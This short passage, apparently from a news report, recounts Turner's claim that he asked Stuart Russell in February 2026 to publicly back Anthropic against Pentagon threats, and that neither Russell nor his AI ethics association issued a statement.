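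Researchers who stay at universities don't always use their independence. Turner writes that in February 2026 he asked Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At its conference in Paris, he called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket," and the association promised to poll its members about a statement. According to Turner, the poll never took place, and neither Russell nor the association issued a statement.

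Russell had said he would act before the Pentagon's deadline only if he had time. Turner's account of their private conversations is one-sided. Turner publicly criticised Google's deal while still at DeepMind, but he published the full story only after resigning.
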